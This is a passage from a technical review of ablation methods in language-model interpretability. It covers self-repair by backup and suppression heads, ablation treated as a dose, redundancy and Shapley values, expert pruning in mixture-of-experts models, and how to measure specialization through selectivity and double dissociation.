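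In a separate experiment on 2,000 new prompts, Gupta and colleagues set the deficit near 0.8 logits. They then repeated the ablation while holding the suppression heads and the main backup heads at their intact outputs at the answer position. Four of the six models are shown here, with all values in logits:

| Pythia model | D | R | B | N | H | H with both responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
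| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

The two smallest models both recovered fully, the 410M model mostly through reduced suppression and the 1B model through its backup response. A single head supplied at least 90% of the 1B model's positive attention response on the prompts used to select backup heads. Yet blocking that head alone added only 0.10 logits of harm, while also blocking the suppression heads raised the harm to about the full deficit. Apparently, one mechanism can compensate when the other is blocked, so these shares describe one particular ablation and aren't fixed properties of the components.

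The 12B model still has useful backup heads. Its attention heads restored a net of only 0.07 logits, but blocking the 34 main backup heads increased the damage by 0.30 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads change in the opposite direction and cancel part of the benefit, but they have not tested this. Blocking a head also affects later components.

Larger models have less suppression to release. The suppression heads take about 1.1 logits off the margin in the intact 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model. One possible reason is that smaller models overshoot. When Gupta and colleagues decoded the residual stream after each layer, the right name's margin over the other name was larger partway through than at the end in the four smaller models, but not in the two largest. Late suppression might correct this excess. However, the overshoot disappeared when they compared the right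 name with the average of all other tokens.

The evidence that compensation weakens with model size comes mainly from one task and one trained model per size, although Gupta and colleagues found a similar overall trend in the OPT family when they reduced the precision of retrieval heads' weights. Despite the limited evidence, a Δ measured in a small model is a poor estimate of the Δ of a similar head in a large one.

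### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that, even in the intact model, later components respond to an earlier component in proportion to its signal. On this account, ablating the earlier component only changes the signal, and the network does not react to damage at all.

To test this, the study varies the signal gradually. Four models from different families judge whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the attribute asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. If a core neuron's activity is *a*(*x*) on one statement and *a*(*x′*) on its partner, the dose for any replacement value *v* is

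λ = 2(m − v) / (a(x′) − a(x)), where m is the midpoint of the two activities

A dose of 1 is the normal activity, and a dose of −1 is the partner's activity, which points to the wrong verdict. A dose of 0 is the midpoint between the two, which carries no information about the verdict.

Zero ablation can land far outside this range. If the activity is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, the midpoint is 5. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5 for the true statement and +5 for the false one. The experimenter meant to remove the signal, but it is now five times as large in both cases, and reversed for the true statement.

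The study then measures how much a later direction *r*, such as the output of one neuron, contributes to the right verdict at each dose. Between −1 and 1, the contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction is a counterweight if its γ is negative, meaning it opposes the core's signal, and a relay if its γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

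Of 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The response leveled off outside the natural range. The slope γ tended to be larger for directions whose input weights more closely matched what the core writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

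The study follows one counterweight in each family across all the doses, and each opposed the right verdict in the intact model. The one in Qwen, for example, went from −5.7 to +8.7 as the dose fell. Pushing against the core helps the right verdict once the core's signal is reversed, so a counterweight can appear to be compensating when it is still only opposing the core.

The study selected the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to this set. A reliable slope doesn't prove that a straight line is the best description, and the study acknowledges that another smooth curve might also fit. The main experiment covers one task with a one-word answer. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were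 counterweights.

### Neighboring layers that oppose each other

Whole layers also oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, consecutive layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both outputs have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first layer's output. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and usually did not extend beyond the next layer.

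Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution up and down to test whether the second layer responds to it. The second layer's opposition to that contribution changed almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the second layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. They caution that this last effect may come from some other kind of self-repair.

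The correction is also selective. In a typical case, the second layer almost completely cancels some directions in the first layer's output and reinforces others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

Ablating a layer in such a model also removes the next layer's correction of that layer, so the total effect can be smaller than we would expect from the layer's output. This mechanism can't explain all compensation, because GPT-2 does not show the pattern, yet researchers first found backup heads and copy suppression in GPT-2 small.

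### Does repair begin with the damage?

When one component of a trained transformer with frozen weights is ablated, the other components still compute the same functions of their inputs, so the model has no separate repair program that starts after damage. The dispute is better divided into two questions. Do the other components respond gradually to changes in their inputs, or only past some threshold? And were they already counteracting the ablated component in the intact model?

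The evidence suggests that other components compensate gradually. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the contributions and the corrections between neighboring layers both change smoothly.

A gradual response does not settle the second question. Consider two made-up models in which a head contributes 1.0 logits to the right answer:

| | Contributions in the intact model | Contributions after ablation | Direct effect | Total effect |
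|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Head 1.0, suppressor −0.7, sum 0.3 | Head 0, suppressor 0, sum 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Backup | Head 1.0, backup 0, sum 1.0 | Head 0, backup 0.7, sum 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If *x* is the strength of the head's signal, the suppressor contributes −0.7*x* and the backup contributes 0.7(1 − *x*). Both are straight lines with a slope of −0.7, so both components would count as counterweights, but the constant is 0 for the suppressor and 0.7 for the backup. The suppressor was already cancelling most of the head's output before the ablation, and nothing has replaced the head since. In the model with the backup, the head supplied the whole margin before the ablation, and the backup now supplies most of it.

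Both kinds of compensation occur in real models. Copy-suppression heads belong in the first row, as do the counterweights that oppose the right verdict in the intact model. Many backup name movers are closer to the second row, because McDougall and colleagues found that they have no large negative effect in the intact model and begin to support the right name after the ablation. In GPT-2 XL, the backup response was larger than the released suppression. But the backup response is a net change over all other components, so it may include some suppressors that Gupta and colleagues had not identified.

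Another of their experiments suggests that the two kinds of head receive their signals by different routes. In Pythia models, they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. Suppression heads then suppressed less, much as they did after a full ablation. Backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less, so they must be responding to changes elsewhere in the network.

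That would fit what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, several heads may be able to do the same job. The first to do it writes a signal that the job is done, and a later head does the job if that signal is missing. In support, they found that backup heads copy names on other kinds of text and also when given the input that the name movers normally receive. But they also report that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have substitutes, which counts against the hypothesis.

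So later components are sensitive to a component before it is ablated. This doesn't mean that all self-repair is an illusion created by ablation, because a backup head can make a contribution after the ablation that it didn't make before.

### Which effect answers which question about reliance?

The total effect is how much worse the frozen model does without the component. It is the right quantity for someone who wants to delete the component, and it is evidence about how irreplaceable the component is. Both points hold whether the compensation comes from released suppression or from a backup, since the final output is the same in either case.

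The direct effect measures how much a component itself contributes directly to the answer, so it is better evidence of use than the total effect when a backup exists. A backup that takes over completely would reduce the total effect to zero but leave the direct effect unchanged. But the direct effect can also be misleading. If a later component always cancels the output, which is how McGrath and colleagues model erasure, the direct effect is large although the output makes no difference to the prediction. A component can also be essential without contributing directly to the answer. In GPT-2 small, one group of heads acts almost entirely by causing the name movers to ignore one of the names.

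| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| How much would the model lose if the component were deleted? | Total effect |
| How much does the component itself write toward the answer? | Direct effect |
| How much do later components depend on its output? | Path patching from the component to those components |
| How large would the harm be if known substitutes did not respond? | Ablation with the substitutes held at their intact outputs |

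The last measurement comes closest to separating use from irreplaceability, but it requires finding the substitutes first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Holding components fixed can also put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, which may be one reason the harm in the 2.8B model reached twice the deficit.

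Any of these measurements can use loss instead of logits. To express compensation in nats, a researcher can ablate the component twice on the same text, once with all later components and the final normalization held at their intact values and once as usual:

compensation in nats = Δ(later components held) − Δ(ordinary ablation)

McDougall and colleagues made a similar comparison for their copy-suppression head and found that most of its effect on the loss was direct. The ordinary Δ therefore measures this head's contribution reasonably well, unlike those of the name movers.

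## What do single ablations miss when components overlap?

Even when no later component responds to an ablation, a single ablation can miss a component because another one was already supplying the same signal. Suppose a later component C reads from two earlier ones, A and B, and the loss rises by 1 nat when C stops working. In an OR circuit, C works if it receives a signal from either A or B, so ablating only one of them leaves the loss unchanged, while ablating both raises it by 1 nat. In an AND circuit, C needs both signals, so ablating A, B or both raises the loss by 1 nat.

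Someone who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the OR circuit. In the AND circuit, the two single effects add up to 2 nats, although ablating both components raises the loss by only 1 nat. Single effects therefore aren't each component's share of the model's performance, and their sum can be much smaller or much larger than the effect of ablating the components together.

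### The but-for test

An ablation tests whether the model would have performed as well without one component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this idea of causation to David Hume and David Lewis. For Lewis, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The test fails in a well-known example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by this test neither rock broke it.

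In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. These are easier to detect than overdetermination, where no single ablation indicates where to look. Backups usually restore only part of the lost logits (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*), so ablating the original component still has a visible effect and also exposes the backup.

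According to Mueller, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. When an effect has several causes in these models, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. But researchers often discard components whose effect falls below some threshold, and overlap can put every component in a group below it. Mueller also argues that missing even a few components is a problem, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a search by single ablations would then consistently miss the same kinds.

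### Interaction and the Shapley value

The interaction between two components is the damage from ablating both, minus the damage from ablating each alone:

interaction = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

It is +1 nat in the OR circuit and −1 in the AND circuit. If A and B contribute independently, it is zero.

Researchers can also run a restoration experiment, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They run the model on a corrupted prompt, so that A and B both have the wrong activity, and then restore the normal activity of one of them. Restoring either component alone recovers the whole nat in the OR circuit and none of it in the AND circuit.

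The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, combines these results in one number per component. Ablate the components one after another in a random order, and record how much damage each adds when its turn comes. A component's Shapley value is the average of that figure over all possible orders. With two components, A comes first in half of the orders, so

Shapley value of A = ½ Δ(A) + ½ [Δ(A and B) − Δ(B)] = Δ(A) + ½ interaction

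The term in square brackets is what restoring A alone would recover. For a pair, the Shapley value is therefore the average of the ablation result and the restoration result.

| Circuit | Δ(A) | Δ(A and B) | Interaction | Recovered by restoring A alone | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent contributions | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

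Unlike single effects, Shapley values always add up to the total damage. But A gets the same value in all three circuits, even though removing it alone would raise the loss by 0, 1 or 0.5 nats, depending on the circuit. For a pair, reporting the ablation and restoration results separately is more informative.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) lists the properties that uniquely determine this way of dividing the total. A component that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable components get equal values, and when two performance measures are added, a component's value for the sum is the sum of its values for each. Since the loss on a corpus is an average over tokens, the last property implies that a component's Shapley value on the corpus is the average of its values on the tokens.

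The main drawback of Shapley values is the computation they require, because *n* components have 2ⁿ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They removed filters in random orders, stopped each run when the network had lost nearly all its accuracy, and spent most of the remaining samples on filters near the boundary of the top 100. Replacing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values by their average outputs cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and doing the same to the top 20 cut it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters didn't change accuracy. The ranking finds filters that matter together, but a Shapley value also includes a component's effect in networks that have already lost many other parts, so it doesn't measure how much the intact model relies on that component.

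Neuroscientists face the same problem with lesions. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which uses many combined lesions to estimate the contributions of a network's elements and their interactions. The method worked on a neurophysiological model and on data from experiments that temporarily switched off brain regions.

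A positive interaction doesn't prove that a model contains an OR circuit. Under the quadratic approximation used earlier, if ablating A and B shifts the activity by δ_A and δ_B,

interaction = δ_Aᵀ F δ_B

The interaction is positive whenever the two shifts change the predictions in similar ways. Its size also depends on the unit. Suppose A and B each add 2 logits to the right answer's margin over a single wrong answer, and the margin is zero without them. Ablating one raises the loss by 0.11 nats and ablating both raises it by 0.67, an interaction of +0.46 nats. Measured in logits, the interaction is zero. The first ablation barely changes the loss because the model is still confident in the right answer.

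Counting changed answers exaggerates overlap even more. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies vision-language models whose prior knowledge conflicts with the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any single head left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. But where the effect was spread over many heads, ablating one still lowered the answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so those heads made separate contributions that counting changed answers misses.

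### Six neurons that can replace one another

A group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B comes close to the overdetermination that was missing in 2024. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 passages ending in "an", zeroing all six changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

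They then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts. Almost all the other MLP neurons in the six layers were at zero throughout, so they contributed little alongside these six.

| Neurons removed | Mean KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| The neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

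The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest of the six. When it is the only one left, the divergence is just 0.68, yet removing it from the full group has almost no effect. The other five compute their outputs before it does, so its removal cannot change them. The small effect therefore reflects redundancy within the group rather than compensation, although layers after the fourteenth may have responded to the removal.

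In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing just one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Single ablations would identify that neuron but miss all six "an" neurons.

Some researchers have stopped relying on single ablations because joint effects like these are common. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed neurons cumulatively from small image classifiers because the joint damage often exceeded the sum of the single effects. The same was true for whole groups of mixers in MambaVision.

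### Can routing statistics predict which experts matter?

Engineers who prune mixture-of-experts models often rank experts by statistics they can collect without ablating anything. Engmann and colleagues tested whether four such statistics predict the damage from removing an expert at a particular token: how often the router picks the expert, the size of its output, the variability of its activity, and its average routing weight when active. They tested each statistic on five layers in each of three models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for a total of 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model.

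For each combination, they took 200 token positions. At each position they zeroed the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic, then separately the one that ranked lowest, and compared the two loss increases. If the statistic predicted how much removing an expert raises the loss, the first increase would reliably be larger. After they corrected for the number of tests and required a t-test and a Wilcoxon test to agree, none of the 60 combinations showed this result. The effect size (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) was below 0.23 in every combination, and its sign varied from layer to layer.

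A test that finds no effect may be too weak to detect one, so Engmann and colleagues repeated it with the routing weight at the token itself instead of an average over the corpus. This gave an effect size of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer, with p = 0.0013 on the t-test, and they conclude that the method could detect a real effect. But that effect is only slightly larger than the largest of the 60, which was 0.222 in Qwen's last layer and which they treated as noise because the Wilcoxon test did not confirm it. The Wilcoxon p-value for the routing weight, 0.019, also misses its corrected threshold of 0.01. With 200 positions per test, the results are strong evidence against a large, reliable effect but can't rule out a modest one.

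The null result also concerns single ablations, which can be uninformative when components overlap. In Qwen, experts with higher routing weights did move the residual stream further, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74 in the five layers. But if the model can absorb the loss of almost any one expert, there is hardly any damage for routing weights or any other statistic to predict. Engmann and colleagues similarly conclude that ranking methods for pruning succeed in such layers because removing nearly any expert is harmless.

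They also removed up to seven of OLMoE's eight active experts at once, starting with the highest routing weight. Mean loss increases, in nats, were:

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In layer 15, each of the first six expert removals adds 0.05 to 0.08 nats of loss, so on average the experts there contribute almost independently. In the layers Engmann and colleagues tested from 0 to 9, loss rises little even after seven experts are removed. They attribute this to redundancy, but they never removed the eighth expert. Doing so would distinguish an OR circuit, which shows damage only once its last member is removed, from a layer that does nothing.

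### Redundant, compensated or idle?

A small Δ has at least three possible causes, and each predicts a different result in further experiments.

| Cause | What the component contributes | After ablating it alone | After ablating it together with its substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Something other components also supply | Other components need not change | Large damage |
| Compensation | Something useful in the intact model | Later components change and offset the loss | Large damage |
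| Idle component | Little or nothing | Nothing changes | No extra damage |

Redundancy within the layer seems unlikely to fully explain the results in OLMoE's early layers, because the one remaining expert had the lowest routing weight of the eight. Components in other layers may have compensated, or the removed experts may contribute little. Removing one expert moved the residual stream about 41 times as far in layer 15 as in layer 0, which fits the second possibility. But these distances are not scaled by the stream's norm, so they don't establish that the early experts contribute little.

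Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of idle components while training models with 768 routed experts per layer. In the lower layers, the size of the experts' weights fell to less than a tenth of its initial value. Training and validation loss kept falling normally, and the router kept spreading tokens evenly across the experts, so neither measure revealed the problem. When Jin and colleagues switched off every routed expert in an affected layer, the model's quality hardly changed. Because they ablated the whole set, the experts could not have been compensating for one another, and experts with such small weights leave later layers little to compensate for. Jin and colleagues also report collapsed layers in the open models MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max.

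The collapse came partly from the optimizer. The experts' gradients became so small that a constant meant to prevent division by zero limited their updates, while weight decay kept shrinking the weights. Changing that constant restored the size of the weights but did not improve downstream performance accordingly, so large weights don't prove that an expert is useful.

A layer that a trained network doesn't use could still have learned something useful under different training. In a 180-billion-parameter model, Jin and colleagues trained an early layer to predict the next token directly during the first 4,000 of 135,000 training steps. This prevented the layer's collapse and raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 2.8 points. Ablating the collapsed layer in the original model could only show that the trained network wasn't using it.

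### Choosing which components to ablate together

Testing every combination is feasible only for the smallest groups. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about 487,000 triples, so researchers need a way to pick promising sets.

One remedy is sequential ablation, which ablates the components already found and then searches the damaged model for others. The original study of the indirect object task found its backup name movers this way. The method works well for preemption, but a greedy search that discards any connection whose removal does little harm can miss part of an OR circuit. If A and B can each do the job alone, the search discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

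In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced this arbitrariness by combining ablation with restoration. They classified a connection as part of an AND circuit if only ablation found it, as part of an OR circuit if only restoration did, and as an independent contribution if both did. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, the combined search reduced the average difference between two runs of one pruning method by about 90 connections.

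Chen and colleagues checked the labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection did little, which follows almost directly from how they had chosen it. The AND connections were a better test. Removing two of them did about as much damage as removing one. Almost all the OR connections came from components with the same function, such as several heads that copy names, while AND connections usually joined different functions. The labels are sensitive to cutoffs. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some independent contributions look like AND or OR circuits, so they kept the same number of connections from each search.

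Components that often matter on the same inputs are also good candidates. To find the "an" neurons, Shilov and colleagues used gradients on ten million prompts to estimate which neurons mattered for each prediction, then grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. Their groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. On the other prompts, the method may have missed a group, or there may be no small group to find.

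When many components carry the same information, a researcher can ablate that information instead of individual components. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that disabling a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends ablating the corresponding direction in the layer's activity, which removes the signal from every unit that carries it.

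Joint ablations can mislead in the opposite way. If A raises the right answer's logit by 1 and B lowers it by 1, ablating both changes nothing, though ablating either one would. For this reason, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require that the parts of a model judged unimportant for an input can be removed in any combination. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into about 10,000 active pieces and trained a second network to predict which ones matter at each token, on average 205. Then they removed the other pieces, fully or partly, in two ways. Random removals raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84 nats. For adversarial removals, an optimizer looked for the most harmful combination, and the KL divergence from the intact model depended on how long it searched:

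| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Pieces that look dispensable under random removal can evidently ruin the predictions when the wrong combination is removed. This damage doesn't show that the intact model relies heavily on them. Inactive pieces add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, and an optimizer can remove exactly those that were cancelling the noise from the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore suggest testing the combinations that someone might realistically ablate, on the inputs that person cares about, rather than aiming for complete robustness.

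## Does a larger loss increase mean that a component is more specialized?

When components overlap, removing one raises loss only a little because the others still supply the same signal. It seems to follow that if removing a component raises loss a lot, nothing else in the model can do its work, so it must have learned a specialized role during training. This matters for mixture-of-experts models because experts that learn the same things waste parameters, so developers want experts that the model can't easily replace.

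### Removing the top experts in DeepSeekMoE

Dai and colleagues made the clearest use of this argument when they compared DeepSeekMoE with GShard, an older mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of their DeepSeekMoE model has one shared expert and 63 small routed experts, seven of which run for each token. The GShard model has 16 large experts per layer and runs two for each token. They made the GShard experts 1.5 times their normal size, which gave both models the same baseline loss of 1.808 nats on the Pile, a large and varied text collection.

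For each token, Dai and colleagues barred the experts with the highest routing scores, up to a quarter of the total, and let the router pick its usual number from the rest. Loss rose more steeply in DeepSeekMoE than in the comparison model. They concluded that DeepSeekMoE's routed experts are less redundant and that each is harder to replace.

The comparison is fairly well balanced, because barring an eighth of the experts removes both of GShard's usual choices and all seven of DeepSeekMoE's, leaving only substitutes in either model. But the loss can rise both because the token no longer gets the output of its usual experts and because it gets output from experts that the router would not have picked. These substitutes may do especially badly if they were trained on a narrow range of other tokens. Switching off the top experts without substituting others would help separate the two effects.

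Dai and colleagues also reduced the number of active routed experts, which drops the lowest-scoring ones first. With four active instead of seven, DeepSeekMoE was still comparable to a normal-sized GShard model, whose loss is 1.867, so removing three experts raised the loss by roughly 0.06 nats. They took this as a sign that DeepSeekMoE finds the knowledge a token needs more accurately. They therefore treated both a large loss increase in one test and a small one in another as evidence for the design. The two results are compatible, since a token's top experts may hold most of the knowledge it needs, but they show that the claim "each routed expert is hard to replace" is too broad.

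A third experiment in the same paper is a counterexample to the inference that a large Δ indicates specialization. Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert, which is not specialized, since it is the only expert that processes every token. They activated one more routed expert to keep the amount of computation the same. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, and an increase of 0.61 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token almost in half.

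### Irreplaceable and specialized components

Dai and colleagues call experts specialized when each acquires "non-overlapping and focused knowledge", a definition that is confusing because it combines two properties. Knowledge is non-overlapping if no other expert has it, which makes the expert irreplaceable. Knowledge is focused if it concerns only certain inputs, which is what specialization means here. A component can have either property without the other.

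| | Matters for few kinds of input | Matters for nearly every input |
|---|---|---|
| **No full substitute** | The copying neuron in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal alone changed predictions drastically | DeepSeekMoE's shared expert |
| **Good substitutes** | Any one of the six Llama neurons that promote vowel-initial words after "an" | Either of two identical general-purpose blocks, if a model had them |

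If ablating a component causes a large loss increase on one dataset, that is evidence that the model relies heavily on the component. It doesn't show whether the component is specialized, because a single average hides differences between kinds of input. To measure specialization, a researcher has to ablate the same component on several tasks and compare the loss increases.

### Selectivity and double dissociation

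One simple measure is a selectivity ratio. For a component *c* and a task A,

selectivity for A = Δ on A / average Δ on the other tasks

A ratio near 1 means that removing the component hurts all the tasks about equally. Here are three made-up components, with loss increases in nats:

| Component removed | Δ on code | Δ on prose | Selectivity | Δ on a corpus that is 10% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
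| P | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 for code | 0.058 |
| Q | 0.03 | 0.30 | 10 for prose | 0.273 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.1 for code | 0.855 |

R has the largest loss increase on both kinds of text but is barely selective. On the mixed corpus, ranking the components by Δ gives the reverse of their order by selectivity, partly because P matters only for the rarer kind of text.

P's result alone is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. It doesn't prove that P specializes in code, because code might be more sensitive than prose to any kind of damage. Removing Q hurts prose more than code, which makes that explanation much less likely. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite results a double dissociation and have long used it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

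The ratio is unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. If P's loss increase on prose were 0.01 nats instead of 0.02, its selectivity would double to 40, although a difference that small could easily be sampling error. If removing P slightly improved the predictions on prose, the ratio would be negative and meaningless. A study should therefore report both loss increases alongside the ratio.

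A size-matched null can correct for differences in sensitivity between tasks:

adjusted selectivity = (Δ on A / null's Δ on A) / (Δ on B / null's Δ on B)

Suppose ablating a component raises loss by 0.40 nats on code and 0.04 on prose, a ratio of 10. If a scrambled shift of the same size raises loss by 0.30 and 0.03, its ratio is also 10, so the adjusted ratio is 10 divided by 10, or 1. The component then looks specialized for code only because loss on code is more sensitive to shifts of that size.

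Two lesions of different severity can also produce a double dissociation when both remove the same resource. Suppose each unit of damage raises loss on task A by 0.3 nats. Loss on task B is unchanged by the first unit, then rises by 0.8 nats with each further unit. A one-unit lesion raises loss by 0.3 nats on A and not at all on B, while a three-unit lesion raises it by 0.9 nats on A and 1.6 on B. The first lesion looks selective for A and the second for B. Scaling each ablation up gradually would reveal the mistake, because both components would produce the same pair of curves.

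### Circuits that are necessary but not specific

Li and Subramani compared ablations across six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate which tenth of the model's units mattered most. The task's circuit consisted of the units that were in this top tenth for at least half of the examples. The units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks in one analysis and single MLP neurons in another. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

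Their specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop on that task when other tasks' circuits are removed. Because the gap compares circuits on a single task, differences in sensitivity between tasks don't distort it. But removing some circuits may disturb the model more than removing others, which would distort the gap. The selectivity ratio avoids this problem because it compares the effects of removing one component on different tasks.

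| Units in the circuit | Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit (EAP-IG, RelP) | Specificity gap in percentage points (EAP-IG, RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 |

For most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and blocks did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of each. As the small gaps in the first row show, this result alone is not enough to report a circuit for addition or for science questions, because a component can matter much more than a random one if every task needs it.

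Circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily. Under EAP-IG, the number of units in both of two tasks' circuits divided by the number in either averaged 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks do general work such as storing knowledge and moving tokens into a useful representation. Even addition and science questions shared components, although earlier studies had taken such sharing as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm.

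Two tasks were exceptions. The components found only in the addition circuit did seem specific to addition, since removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification did not change accuracy on that task.

A gap near zero could also come from a floor effect. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. If zeroing several whole blocks breaks a model completely, accuracy falls to the floor on every task, whichever circuit is removed. Repeating the comparison with loss, measured in nats, would help because loss can keep rising after accuracy reaches zero.

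Blocks and neurons differ in selectivity partly because ablating a block combines the effects of ablating its neurons. Suppose an MLP block contains four groups of neurons, and removing each group raises loss by 0.2 nats on a different task and has no effect on the others. Each group is perfectly selective, but removing the whole block raises loss by 0.2 nats on all four tasks, so the block has a selectivity of 1. A claim that a component is "general-purpose" may therefore hold only at the scale of the ablation.

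The disadvantage of smaller units is that a task's circuit describes only a small part of how the model handles a typical example. Fewer than 5% of the neurons that mattered for such an example belonged to the circuit. Sparse autoencoder latents, which should correspond better to single concepts, did not solve this problem in Gemma-2-2B, where they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

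### Language and reasoning in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports a stronger form of specialization, also in neurons. The study covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers identified the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important. They then ablated these neurons while the model did each of the other tasks, which gave 2,070 combinations of source and target task. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not.

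| Domain whose neurons were ablated | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% | 10.6 |
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% | 44.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% | 4.0 |

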